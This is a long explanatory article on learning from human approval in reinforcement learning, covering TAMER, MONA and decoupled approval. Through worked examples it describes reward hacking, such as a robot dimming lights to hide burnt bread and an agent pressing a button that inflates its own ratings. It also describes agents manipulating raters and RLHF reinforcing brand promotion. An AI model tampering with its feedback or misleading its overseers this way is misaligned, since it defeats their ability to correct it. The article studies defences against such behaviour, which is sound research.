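# Accurate approval feedback: what learning from human approval assumes, and how it might be obtained

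## What is approval feedback, and how does an agent learn from it?

In approval feedback, an overseer (a person, possibly equipped with tools) judges how good an artificial agent's action is in the current situation, taking into account what the action will lead to later. The agent learns to choose the actions that the overseer judges best. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving scores. It began as a quick way for lay people to teach a computer a game. AI safety researchers later adopted it because it changes what an agent can gain by planning ahead.

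### States, actions and returns

Suppose a kitchen robot has to bake bread. At each moment the kitchen is in some *state*. For example, the oven is hot and the dough has not risen. The robot can take one of two *actions*, baking the dough now or waiting an hour. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that scores that step alone. In this example, baking a flat loaf earns 2, baking a well-risen loaf earns 10, and each hour of waiting earns −1 because the household is hungry.

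The *return* adds up the rewards over time. Designers usually make later rewards count for less, by means of a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, baking immediately gives a return of 2, while waiting an hour and then baking gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. These are *action values*. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. It depends on the policy, since waiting is worth 8 only if the robot bakes the dough afterwards.

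Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Its main difficulty is that rewards tend to arrive long after the decisions that led to them. A robot that makes forty choices while baking a loaf of bread gets one score for the finished loaf, and the learning algorithm has to work out, over many loaves, which choices deserve credit. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

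### Reward, comparison and approval

A person could give this robot several kinds of feedback. One is a reward, which scores the present step. If an hour passes and the family gets hungrier, she could give it −1. That reward is correct, but on its own it would teach a short-sighted robot not to wait.

She could also taste two finished loaves and say which she prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for turning a language model into a chat assistant, commonly works this way with pairs of written answers. A second model learns to predict the preferences, and its predictions serve as rewards. The taster doesn't need to know anything about baking, but her judgment covers the whole loaf, so the algorithm still has to determine which steps made one loaf better than the other.

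Approval comes earlier in the process. The overseer looks at the unrisen dough and rates waiting above baking, because she knows the yeast needs time to make it rise. She is judging one action, based on her forecast of how the loaf will turn out. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) represents this judgement as a function δ(s, a). The definition requires only that δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂) if the overseer prefers action a₁ to action a₂ in state s. Scores of 1 for waiting and 0 for baking therefore rank the two actions just as well as scores of 8 and 2. Value advice, a more demanding kind of feedback, would require her to estimate the return itself.

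### Why the agent looks only one step ahead

In the method Uesato and colleagues describe, a designer takes an off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm, uses approval in place of reward, and sets the discount factor γ to 0. This removes every later term from the return. The agent therefore performs *myopic optimisation*, taking whichever action has the highest expected approval in the current state.

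Part of the reason for myopia is arithmetical, because approval already includes the value of what happens later. Suppose the overseer uses the true action values as her ratings. While the dough is unrisen, she gives 8 to waiting and 2 to baking. Once it has risen, she gives 10 to baking and 8 to waiting another hour, since the dough will keep but the household loses an hour. A myopic robot correctly waits until the dough has risen and then bakes.

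Suppose an ordinary algorithm learns from the same ratings with γ at 0.9. Baking the risen dough earns a score of 10 and ends the episode. Waiting earns 8 every hour, and an endless run of discounted 8s adds up to 80, so the robot never bakes. Each 8 was a sound judgement that good bread was on its way, but the algorithm adds up these forecasts as if each were a separate reward.

Setting γ to 0 cures this, but the algorithm then no longer uses the loaf's quality to evaluate the decision to wait. If the overseer scored only the immediate step, the robot would compare 2 with −1 and always make flat bread. Her ratings therefore have to account for an action's later effects. Google DeepMind's training method MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, makes this explicit (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Its score for an action has two parts, the instantaneous reward and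 the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Waiting would score −1 on the first part and +9 on the second, and the overseer would have to understand dough to give it the 9.

An agent that learns this way can still act sensibly over long stretches. Farquhar and colleagues point to language models, which learn by predicting one fragment of text at a time but produce coherent paragraphs. The designer also chooses the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues count a step as ending wherever the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to, so a single action might be a keystroke or a whole draft of a program. The overseer has to judge more of the future at once when the action is larger.

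### From Tetris trainers to approval-directed agents

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, is an early system of this kind. A human trainer watches a program play Tetris, in which the player clears rows by filling them with falling blocks, and gives it positive or negative scores. The program uses these scores to learn a model that predicts the trainer's scores. It describes the board by 22 numbers, including the height of each column and the number of holes. For each place the falling piece could land, it works out how those numbers would change, predicts the score the trainer would give, and chooses the placement with the highest predicted score. When the trainer gives a real score, the program adjusts its model to reduce the error, and it treats silence as no information.

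The program maximises the immediate score and ignores the return. Knox and Stone justified this by assuming that the trainer already takes each action's long-term implications into account. A year later, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) made the same point in terms of credit assignment. An attentive trainer who judges a move and its long-run effects within moments has done most of the credit assignment herself, so the machine is left with ordinary learning from labelled examples.

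This works best when the trainer has time to respond to each action. Tetris allowed more than a second per move. In the other test, a simulated car had to rock back and forth between two hills to gain momentum. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, so the algorithm had to spread each signal over the car's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while most of the self-taught programs in the comparison cleared almost none at that stage. The best of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, far more than the human-trained agents ever did. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought they could teach the agent nothing more.

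Knox and Stone suspected that the learning algorithm, rather than the trainers, kept the agent's best performance low. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn quickly from approval, but it gives little evidence of how good the trainers' foresight was. They also expected a trainer's standards to rise as the agent improves, so that the same move would earn less praise later, though they had not tested this.

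Later work applied the method to neural networks. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the video game Bowling, after a short practice session. Every agent eventually matched or beat its trainer's average score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of a user who teaches an agent to do a backflip without being able to do one. Judging an action can evidently be easier than performing it. Both of these tasks are easy to judge, however, because a bad throw or a bad landing is obvious within seconds.

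Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the idea a different purpose in 2014, when he proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates the rating its overseer would give each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer may never actually give these ratings, whereas a TAMER agent predicts scores that its trainer does give.

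Christiano contrasted approval-directed agents with goal-directed agents, which choose whatever will bring about a specified outcome. Someone has to specify that outcome correctly in advance, and a capable system that pursues a slightly wrong goal may work against any attempt to correct it. An overseer who rates actions can change her mind when she rates the next one. Christiano therefore expected mistakes to be milder. If an overseer got bored and rated carelessly, the agent would do half-hearted work, and she would soon notice.

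He accepted that the agent would be limited by either its own ability or its overseer's, whichever was lower. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when it could have found better ones. He hoped to start with simple agents and simple overseers and make both more capable together.

### What designers hoped to gain, and the price

The two DeepMind papers take up Christiano's idea because an agent that learns from its return can benefit from influencing how its later work is scored. Suppose the kitchen robot dims the lights before the overseer inspects the crust. Dimming earns nothing at the time, but burnt loaves then score better. The algorithm credits some of that gain to the dimming, so the robot learns to do it more often, whether or not anyone has noticed. This is reward hacking, behaviour that scores well on the training signal but that the designers would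 not want if they understood it.

Under myopic optimisation, dimming the lights earns only the rating for that action, and an overseer has no reason to rate it well, even if she hasn't seen through the trick. Farquhar and colleagues prove a formal version of this claim. Ordinary training gives an agent choosing its present action an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state and score. ("Incentive" here means what the training objective favours, which need not be anything the agent has in mind.) Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of the method's developers, sums up the target of this training as "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good".

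This protection is incomplete. The agent can still gain by manipulating its current score, for instance by making a bad action sound wise to the person rating it. An action might also tamper with the record of its own rating. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to address this problem, by having the overseer rate a query action sampled independently of the one the agent takes. Finally, a model may have learned long-range scheming elsewhere in its training. Myopic optimisation stops reinforcing such plans but does not guarantee that the agent will never follow one.

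MONA also limits an agent's performance. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, experts watching the second game thought its 37th move was a blunder, and recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would struggle to produce such a move, because a human overseer would not have seen the point of it beforehand. They advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025 because they thought the risks from those systems were too limited to justify the loss in performance.

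Approving of an action that turns out badly is a worse mistake for the overseer than overlooking a brilliant one. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would eventually register the bad outcome and change its policy. When the discount factor γ is 0, later scores don't affect how the agent values the earlier action, so the error stays in the training signal until the overseer changes her mind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* similarly says that myopic training requires the user to solve the credit assignment problem and leaves her responsible for avoiding long-term harm.

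The method therefore depends on the overseer's approval being accurate. In their theory, Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer knows the environment well enough that following her approval at each step also yields the best expected return. In their experiments, the overseer was a network that had already learned the task from its true rewards. The first assumption they list at the end of the paper is "This work assumes access to accurate approval feedback." They leave the question of how to obtain it to future work.

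## What does it mean for approval to be accurate?

An overseer's approval can be sincere but wrong. Uesato and colleagues' definition requires only that her scores match her preferences. An agent that learns perfectly from such scores ends up with what they call an approval-optimal policy, which has the highest possible expected approval in every state. Whether that policy also earns the highest return depends on their further assumption that her approval is accurate.

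If the overseer's scores report what she thinks, she satisfies the definition, but she can still violate the assumption because her preference depends on a forecast of what each action will lead to.

### Patching the symptom or finding the cause

Suppose a software agent looks after an online shop whose website keeps freezing. Under action A it patches the symptom by restarting the site, which earns a reward of 5 now and nothing later. Under action B it looks for the cause. The search earns nothing in itself, but it allows a proper repair on the next step, which earns 10. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the action values are:

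Q(A) = 5

Q(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The agent should therefore choose B. An overseer who judges by visible results will prefer A, because A gives her a working site, while B gives her a frozen site and a diagnosis. Her scores faithfully reflect that preference, as the definition requires, and an agent that follows them gets 4 points less return than it would from B.

B is an intermediate step, and as David Lindner told Filan, the immediate reward for such steps will often be zero. All 9 points have to come from the overseer's foresight.

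### How much does the overseer have to get right?

A third action, C, is to ignore the problem, and it is worth 0. With this action included, the overseer's ratings could be right to four different degrees.

| What she gets right | Example ratings for B, A and C | What this is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | 3, 1, 2 | An agent that can recognise each state and always takes the top-rated action |
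| The whole ranking | 3, 2, 1 | The same agent when the best action may be unavailable |
| The differences | 109, 105, 100 | An agent that has to average over situations or trade off one mistake against another |
| The numbers themselves | 9, 5, 0 | A system that compares ratings from different states |

Uesato and colleagues' link between approval and return requires only that the top-scoring action in every state is the best one. If several actions tie for the top score, all of them must be best, since the agent might choose any of them. Any stronger kind of accuracy is also sufficient. They point out that their results hold for an overseer who estimates returns numerically, because such estimates also rank the actions correctly.

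Ratings that get only the best action right are little help when the agent can't take that action. If the shop refuses access to the server's files, the agent can't choose B, and with the ratings in the table's first row it will ignore the problem. If the ratings rank all the actions correctly, it will at least restart the site.

Even a perfect ranking can mislead an agent that knows less than its overseer. Suppose the overseer can see whether the shop keeps error logs and the agent can't. B is worth 9 if the shop keeps logs and −10 if it doesn't, because the search then crashes the shop's other systems. A is worth 5 either way, and 60% of shops keep logs. If the overseer gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, B averages 0.6 and A averages 0.4, so the agent chooses B. But B's true average value is 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 10 = 1.4, while A's is 5. The overseer ranked the actions correctly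 in every case, but her scores didn't reflect that choosing B over A loses much more without logs than it gains with them.

The size of the differences between ratings also matters because any real agent makes some mistakes, and its designers want it to avoid the serious ones. Imitation learning, in which the agent copies a demonstrator's actions, often penalises a trivial departure as heavily as a disastrous one. Uesato and colleagues note that an overseer can do better by giving all the options nearly equal approval when a choice is unimportant. Training then concentrates on the choices where her ratings differ widely.

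The level of the ratings usually makes no difference. Consider an agent that chooses B with probability p and A otherwise, and adjusts p to raise its expected approval:

expected approval = p × δ(B) + (1 − p) × δ(A)

The effect of a small increase in p is δ(B) − δ(A), which is 4 whether she rates the actions 9 and 5 or 109 and 105. An offset shared by all the actions in a state therefore doesn't change the average update, although it can make individual updates noisier. Uesato and colleagues removed it in their experiments by subtracting the average estimated value of all the actions in a state from the estimated value of each one, which would turn 9 and 5 into 2 and −2. Their proof about corruption, meaning changes to the feedback after the overseer gives it, also relies on shared offsets cancelling out.

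An overseer in a generous mood can therefore add 100 to every action's score without changing their ranking. But if she adds 5 only to actions with visible results, A rises to 10 and beats B.

MONA needs more than a correct ranking of actions' future prospects, because its agent adds the overseer's approval to an immediate reward. For example, action A might have an immediate reward of 5 and no future prospects, while action B has no immediate reward and prospects worth 9. B is better overall, but if the overseer scores prospects from 0 to 1, A totals 5 and B totals 1, so the agent chooses A even though she ranked the prospects correctly. Her approval has to be on the same scale as the reward, though adding a constant to all her scores in a state wouldn't change the agent's choice.

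The level matters when ratings from different states are compared with each other. Farquhar and colleagues describe a variant of MONA that optimises the rewards of several steps plus the overseer's approval at the end. Suppose the overseer feels relieved whenever a site is running and gives every action there an extra 10 points. A one-step agent can't gain from this, but an agent that looks several steps ahead could learn to restart sites just to get the extra points.

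### Whose later behaviour does the forecast assume?

B is worth 9 only if the agent repairs the fault properly once it has found it. Suppose it botches the repair half the time and earns nothing when it does. The repair is then worth 5 on average, B is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and A becomes the right answer. Although the fault and the rewards haven't changed, an overseer who rates B above A is now wrong, because that rating is correct only for a competent agent.

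Accuracy therefore depends on which later behaviour she assumes. She could assume that the agent will act optimally from then on. Uesato and colleagues used an approval signal in their experiments that approximated this standard, but wrote that approval should ideally be based on the agent's current policy, since that policy determines what an action leads to.

Tracking the current policy is awkward for a person because the right answer changes during training. The overseer should prefer A while the agent does its repairs badly. Once it repairs reliably, she should switch to B, even though she is looking at the same frozen website. If she doesn't notice the improvement, her approval will keep the agent restarting sites. Uesato and colleagues thought this might be an unnatural kind of judgement to ask of people, and left the question of how much it matters for later study.

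The more generous standard has some merit when the agent can still learn. If the overseer approves of B from the start, the agent keeps reaching the repair step, where her feedback can teach it to repair well. Each attempt scores 0.5 points less than restarting the site, but the eventual gain is 4 points. If the agent will never improve, perhaps because its tools are inadequate, the same approval leads it to lose half a point every time.

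She could also imagine finishing the job herself. Farquhar and colleagues consider this one of the safest ways to construct approval, because an action earns approval only if it would help her reach the goal. It is also the most restrictive. If she doesn't know how to repair a server, a diagnosis is worthless to her, so she will approve of A even if the agent could have done the repair. They expect she will often do better to predict how useful an action would be if the agent carried on, without watching what it does next, because people find it easier to evaluate a plan than to invent and execute one.

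It isn't obvious which of these standards people apply when nobody instructs them. Work on human preferences usually assumes that a person comparing two stretches of behaviour adds up the rewards in each. She would then prefer A's first step, which earns 5, to B's, which earns 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes this model as a poor match for how people give preferences, and favours one in which they judge how far behaviour falls short of the best available. This measure, called the optimal advantage, is 0 for B and 5 − 9 = −4 for A, so she would prefer B. If that model is right, people tend towards the generous standard and will overrate ambitious actions by clumsy agents.

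### What MONA's theorems guarantee

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about approval of known quality. The first is that a MONA agent with what they call ideal approval learns an optimal policy. Approval is ideal when the overseer's approval of an action equals the discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state, assuming optimal behaviour from then on.

The proof takes three steps.

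1. In each state, the agent chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval.
2. With ideal approval, that sum is exactly the optimal action value Q*. For the broken website it is 5 + 0 for A and 0 + 9 for B.
3. Choosing the action with the highest Q* loses nothing if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. The same is true of its next choice, and the one after that. An agent that chooses this way in every state therefore never loses anything.

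Farquhar and colleagues call this an existence proof. It shows that looking only one step ahead doesn't by itself rule out optimal behaviour. But to supply ideal approval, an overseer would have to know the value of every situation under perfect play, and nobody knows that for most tasks worth automating. The third step also requires an agent that reliably takes its top-scoring action. The agent that can't help botching repairs would follow ideal approval to B and get 4.5.

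The second theorem replaces perfect play with an expert's play, which may be far from perfect. Approval now equals the discounted value of the next state, assuming the expert takes over from there. Under the theorem, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert from every starting state.

This is because the agent can always choose the expert's action. It picks whichever action scores best with the expert taking over afterwards, so one choice by the agent followed by the expert is at least as good as the expert throughout. The same argument applies in the next state, so two choices by the agent followed by the expert are at least as good as one. By repeating the argument, we can hand the whole task to the agent one choice at a time without lowering the return.

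Suppose the expert always looks for the cause, but then does a careful repair, worth 10, only half the time and a hasty one, worth 0, the other half. Her return is 4.5, and an imitator that copied her exactly would get the same. A MONA agent compares 5 for A with 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for B, so it restarts the site and gets 5.

That is better than the expert but still well short of 9. If the agent reached the repair step, it would choose the careful repair, because the immediate reward there favours it, and B would then earn 9. The approval doesn't reflect this, because it is based on what the expert would achieve after each diagnosis. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as a one-step improvement on the expert, and imitation as a zero-step one. A second round of training, with approval that reflected the improved agent's behaviour, would give B 9 points and move the agent to the optimal policy.

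This second result is more useful because somebody might have the knowledge it requires. But the expert must still know how well she would do from any state the agent might choose, including states she would never have got into herself. Many people are good at a job but can't put a value on half-finished work. The guarantee also covers only the reward used in training. If the shop's reward counted restarts and ignored lost orders, the agent would match or beat the expert at collecting that reward, but the guarantee wouldn't cover how many orders it lost.

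### How much can an error cost?

Real approval will differ somewhat from the true values. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), Singh and Yee proved a limit on the loss that such errors can cause. Their result is about algorithms that estimate values, but the algebra is the same when the estimates come from a person.

Suppose the overseer's rating of every action in every state is within ε (epsilon) of its optimal action value. In some state the best action is a*, but the agent chooses b because its rating is at least as high. The rating of b is at most ε above its true value, and the rating of a* is at most ε below. Therefore:

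Q*(s, b) + ε ≥ δ(s, b) ≥ δ(s, a*) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − ε

Comparing the two ends shows that b is worth at most 2ε less than a*. In the website example the true gap is 4, so an overseer whose errors stay below 2 will always rate B higher. If her errors can reach 2.1, she might rate A at 7.1 and B at 6.9. The agent would then choose A and lose 4, just within the limit of 4.2.

That calculation supposes that the agent behaves optimally after its mistake. In fact it continues to follow the same overseer and may lose another 2ε on the next step, which the discount reduces to 2εγ, and so on. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) uses the same summation for agents whose every choice is slightly worse than the best. The total is:

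loss ≤ 2ε + 2εγ + 2εγ² + … = 2ε / (1 − γ)

*Upper bounds on policy loss*, a set of online notes, gives a compact modern proof of this result.

With ε at 0.05 and γ at 0.99, the loss is at most 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1 / 0.01 = 100, so the agent loses at most a tenth of it. Singh and Yee explain informally that the agent does no worse than one that loses about twice the error at each step.

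But to keep the error to 0.05, the person giving the ratings has to estimate every action value to within a two-thousandth of the possible range, which in this task is 0 to 100. If she is off by 1 point, which would be remarkably accurate for a human forecast, the limit is 2 / 0.01 = 200. That is twice the highest total reward the agent could get, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

The proof compares two actions in the same state, so anything she adds to both ratings cancels. This makes the accuracy requirement much easier to meet. She may have no idea whether the shop's future is worth 40 or 90, as long as her ratings of the actions are accurate to within ε once any shared offset is removed. In many situations most of the future is the same whichever action the agent takes, so she only has to judge the part that differs.

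The bound is also a worst case, reached only if she errs in the most harmful direction step after step. But ε is her largest error, so it can be large even when her average error is small. If she judges 999 actions perfectly and overrates the thousandth by 50 points, ε is 50, and an agent that looks for the highest rating is quite likely to find that action.

Nobody can calculate ε without knowing the true values. Singh and Yee mention a substitute based on how consistent the ratings are from one step to the next. If the overseer rates the search at 9 and then, with the cause in front of her, rates the repair at 10, her ratings are consistent, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she had rated the search at 4, the discrepancy would be 5. Where she knows the immediate rewards, the largest such discrepancy, divided by 1 − γ, gives an upper limit on ε. Unfortunately, this division makes the limit large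 when γ is close to 1. With γ at 0.99, discrepancies of no more than 0.05 still allow an ε of 5, and the limit on the loss rises to 1,000.

A policy with a small loss can also fail completely, as Singh and Yee warn. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 only for reaching a goal fifty steps away. With γ at 0.9, reaching the goal is worth about 0.005 at the start. An overseer whose ratings are all within 0.01 of the truth might not be able to distinguish a plan that reaches the goal from one that never does. Designers have to choose the rewards and the discount so that the differences they care about are larger than the errors they expect.

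### Accurate about what?

The calculations so far have treated 5 and 10 as facts about the website, but somebody had to choose those numbers. In the theory of Uesato and colleagues, a reward function describes the user's intended task, which makes accuracy measurable in a laboratory. Their simulated agent collected apples of known value, so they could check its return directly. A shop owner has no such function to check approval against.

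If she did have one, it would be fair to ask why she was giving approval at all, because the rewards can be calculated from exact action values. Subtracting the discounted value of the best next action from each gives 5 − 0 = 5 for restarting the site and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the search. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could use those rewards to work out the consequences and learn the right policy. Perfect approval thus has no advantage over perfect reward and is more work to provide. The argument for approval has to be that people's mistakes are less dangerous when they judge actions than when they specify rewards, and no theorem here establishes that.

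A true reward also differs from the score the system records. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' test tasks, an agent rewrites loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides on each loan using the rewritten text. The scoring favours decisions that secretly take nationality into account. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who bases her approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the agent will score. The traders might spot a hidden hint of nationality in the rewritten text and correctly predict a high score. Approval based on this accurate forecast would reward the agent for the hint.

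One could instead take the overseer's present opinion as the target, which has the advantage that she can simply state it. There is also a safety argument for this choice. Uesato and colleagues imagine that designers train a personal assistant to maximise its user's satisfaction, and it learns to make her easier to please. They would like the assistant to conform to her current preferences and have no incentive to change them.

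An opinion about an action mixes what the overseer wants with what she expects to happen. The owner who prefers a restart may not realise that the site will freeze again tomorrow. In that case she is wrong by her own standards, and treating her opinion as the truth doesn't help her. Or she may know this but need the site running for a sale that ends tonight. Then her approval is right, and it was a mistake to value the later repair at 10. She would give the same rating in both cases, so the only way to tell whether she is wrong is to ask for her reasons.

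An approval-directed agent aims at something in between, the rating its overseer would give after considering the action at length. On reflection, she may discover that the site will freeze again, but she can still care about tonight's sale. Reflection can't supply knowledge that nobody has yet. The experts who took AlphaGo's 37th move for a blunder were already thinking hard about it, so an overseer's considered judgement may still differ from the true return.

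Years of reflection might change what she cares about, and it isn't clear that the person she is today should be bound by the result. A few hours with the relevant facts are much less likely to change her values, and she can actually spend that long on a sample of actions and compare her conclusions with the ratings she gave in a hurry. Close agreement would show that her quick ratings match her considered view, though both could still be wrong about what the repair is worth.

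## What does decoupled approval prove, and where does it need accurate approval?

An accurate rating doesn't help if it changes before the agent learns from it. Suppose the shop owner types her ratings into a dashboard that the software agent can also reach. Even if she judges an action perfectly, the agent could alter the number she typed. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat this as a separate problem from inaccuracy. They call feedback *accurate* if what the overseer supplies represents what she really wants, and *secure* if the agent can't interfere with it. They note that standard reinforcement learning assumes both. They drop the assumption of security but keep that of accuracy, as do the proofs about decoupled approval.

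### A button that raises every score

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the rewards and the discount factor. Kumar and colleagues add a channel for feedback and call the result a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. Each step runs as follows:

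1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends the overseer a query k, which names an action for her to rate.
2. The overseer replies with her rating, δ(s, k).
3. The action a moves the world to a new state s′.
4. A *corruption function* c converts her rating into c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), and the agent sees only this number.

If c could do anything at all, no algorithm could learn. A function that replaced every rating with 7, for example, would leave no information about what the overseer thinks. Uesato and colleagues therefore restrict their proofs to *additive query-independent corruption*:

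c(s′, k, d) = d + o(s′)

Here d is her rating and o(s′) is an offset. The offset can depend on the new state, and therefore on the action the agent took, but it must not depend on which action the query was about.

The paper's example is a button that increases the agent's feedback score. Suppose the owner's dashboard has a test button that adds 10 to the next rating. Pressing it does nothing for the shop, so she rates it 0, and she rates looking for the cause of the frozen website 9. In ordinary approval learning, the agent always asks about the action it takes, so looking for the cause scores 9 and pressing the button scores 0 + 10 = 10. The agent therefore learns to press the button. Setting γ to 0 doesn't prevent this, because the bonus arrives on the same step as the press.

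A shortcut like this can stop an agent from learning its task. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tested a free reset action as an opportunity to tamper in a small door-and-key task. All 20 training runs solved the task without the reset action, but only 4 of 20 did when it was available. Late in training, agents with the reset action typically used it more than 45 times per episode. These agents learned from an automatic reward signal, not an overseer's approval, but the incentive to take the shortcut is the same.

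### Asking about one action while taking another

The owner could avoid the problem by rating each action before the agent carries it out, since the button press can't affect a rating she has already given. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because the agent would have to wait for her at every step. Decoupled approval achieves something similar without the wait. The agent takes one action and asks her to rate another, which it has drawn separately.

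They apply the idea first to *policy gradients*, a family of methods that store the policy as a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ (theta), and shift them so that well-rated actions become more likely. The decoupled version, DA-PG, works like this:

1. Set the parameters θ to their starting values, then repeat the remaining lines at every time step.
2. Observe the current state s.
3. Draw an action a from the current policy, and independently draw a query k from the same policy.
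4. Carry out a, which leads to the new state s′, and receive the possibly corrupted rating of k. Call this number d̃.
5. Change the parameters to θ + α × d̃ × ∇log π(k | s).

In the last line, π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses k in state s. The gradient ∇log π(k | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make k more likely, and α sets the step size. A high rating therefore moves the policy a long way towards k, and a negative one moves it away. The action a has no direct role in this update, although it determines where the agent goes next and whether anything tampers with the rating. If line 3 used the same action for both a and k, the algorithm would be ordinary policy-gradient learning from approval.

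### Why the offset cancels

Proposition 7 in Uesato and colleagues' paper says that, under this kind of corruption, the average DA-PG update is exactly what it would have been with no corruption at all. Leaving out the step size, the average update is:

E[d̃ ∇log π(k | s)]
= E[(δ(s, k) + o(s′)) ∇log π(k | s)]
= E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[o(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last line can split the offset from the gradient because the offset depends only on the action taken, the gradient depends only on the query, and the agent drew the two independently. The final factor is always zero:

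E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible queries always add up to 1, so changing the parameters can't change their sum. Only the term with the true rating remains, which proves the proposition.

We can check this on the dashboard. Suppose the agent looks for the cause with probability p and presses the button otherwise, and p is its only parameter. In ordinary approval learning, the average update to p is proportional to the difference between the two observed scores, 9 − 10 = −1, so the agent drifts towards the button. Under DA-PG, the agent presses the button on a fraction 1 − p of the steps, which adds 10(1 − p) on average to the ratings of both queries. The difference is then

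[9 + 10(1 − p)] − [0 + 10(1 − p)] = 9

and the agent learns to look for the cause. On a single step it may well press the button, ask about pressing the button and get an undeserved 10. But a press is just as likely to inflate a rating of the other action as the policy is to choose that action, so over many steps there's no net gain. The offsets do add noise, and the agent may need more ratings to learn the same thing.

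An average update in the right direction doesn't guarantee a good final policy. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update never lowers expected approval for a very simple policy, which mixes two fixed policies in an adjustable proportion. They don't prove that a neural network trained with DA-PG will reach the best policy. The proposition is also only about approval, so it applies to the return only if that approval is accurate.

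### Q-learning and a hidden correlation

*Q-learning* keeps an estimated score for each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Its decoupled version, DA-QL, updates the estimate for the query and leaves the others alone. Because this agent works from a table with separate entries, Uesato and colleagues can prove something about where it ends up. Under Proposition 10, the difference between the estimates for any two actions in a state converges, with probability 1, to the difference between the overseer's true ratings:

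Q(s, k) − Q(s, k′) → δ(s, k) − δ(s, k′)

The estimates may all be too high, but the agent still ranks the actions as she does, so its policy of taking the top-ranked action becomes approval-optimal.

The proof requires one more correction because the agent's actions and queries are correlated over the whole of training, even though the agent draws them independently at each step. Both draws depend on its current estimates, which change during training. When the estimates favour the button, the agent is more likely both to press it and to ask about it, so questions about the button tend to fall on steps when the button has just inflated the ratings. DA-QL compensates by dividing the size of each update by the probability of asking that query, which makes updates smaller for common queries and larger for rare ones.

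Uesato and colleagues tested the correction in a task with two actions. One deserved a rating of 1, and the other deserved 0 but added 10 to the feedback. In 98 of 100 runs, DA-QL favoured the better action more than 80% of the time. This happened in 15% of runs without the correction, and in none when the agent asked only about the action it had taken. So sampling the query separately doesn't guarantee the result without the correction.

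### What happens to the overseer's own mistakes

The following step doesn't appear in Uesato and colleagues' paper, but it takes only their algebra. Write the overseer's rating as the accurate rating δ* plus her approval error e:

δ(s, k) = δ*(s, k) + e(s, k)

The offset still cancels, and the average DA-PG update becomes

E[δ*(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[e(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)]

The second term doesn't generally vanish, because the error and the gradient both depend on k. If the overseer's error is the same for every query in a state, it multiplies an average gradient of zero and drops out, as the offset did. But any part of her error that differs between queries remains in the update, so the agent learns to maximise δ* + e. In DA-QL, the difference between two estimates converges to the accurate difference plus e(s, k) − e(s, k′).

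The owner who adds 5 points to any action with visible results rates a restart at 10 and looking for the cause at 9. For an agent choosing between these two, the average update to the probability of looking for the cause is proportional to 9 − 10 = −1, the same push in the wrong direction that the button gave the ordinary approval agent. Independent sampling worked against the button because the bonus depended on the action the agent took. Her error depends on the action she is rating, so decoupling doesn't correct it.

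Random errors do less harm than a consistent preference for visible results, because they average out over enough ratings. For example, she might overrate restarts on some days and underrate them by as much on others.

Consistent errors of this kind also matter when training language models. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback can reinforce an unwanted habit, such as promoting a brand, when that habit tends to accompany good answers. Raters who reward the quality also reward the promotion. This method isn't decoupled approval, but the error varies with the output in a way that decoupling can't remove.

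The overseer's task is easier with tampering itself. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who later worked on MONA, pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter that she doesn't have to recognise tampering. If an assistant proposes rewriting the file that stores her ratings, she only has to see that this wouldn't help it be a good assistant. That seems right for an action with no other purpose. Her task is harder when the assistant proposes upgrading the dashboard, which might be useful but might also raise the assistant's scores. She then has to judge accurately how useful the upgrade would be, and if she overestimates this, she makes an ordinary approval error.

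### Apples and movable ratings

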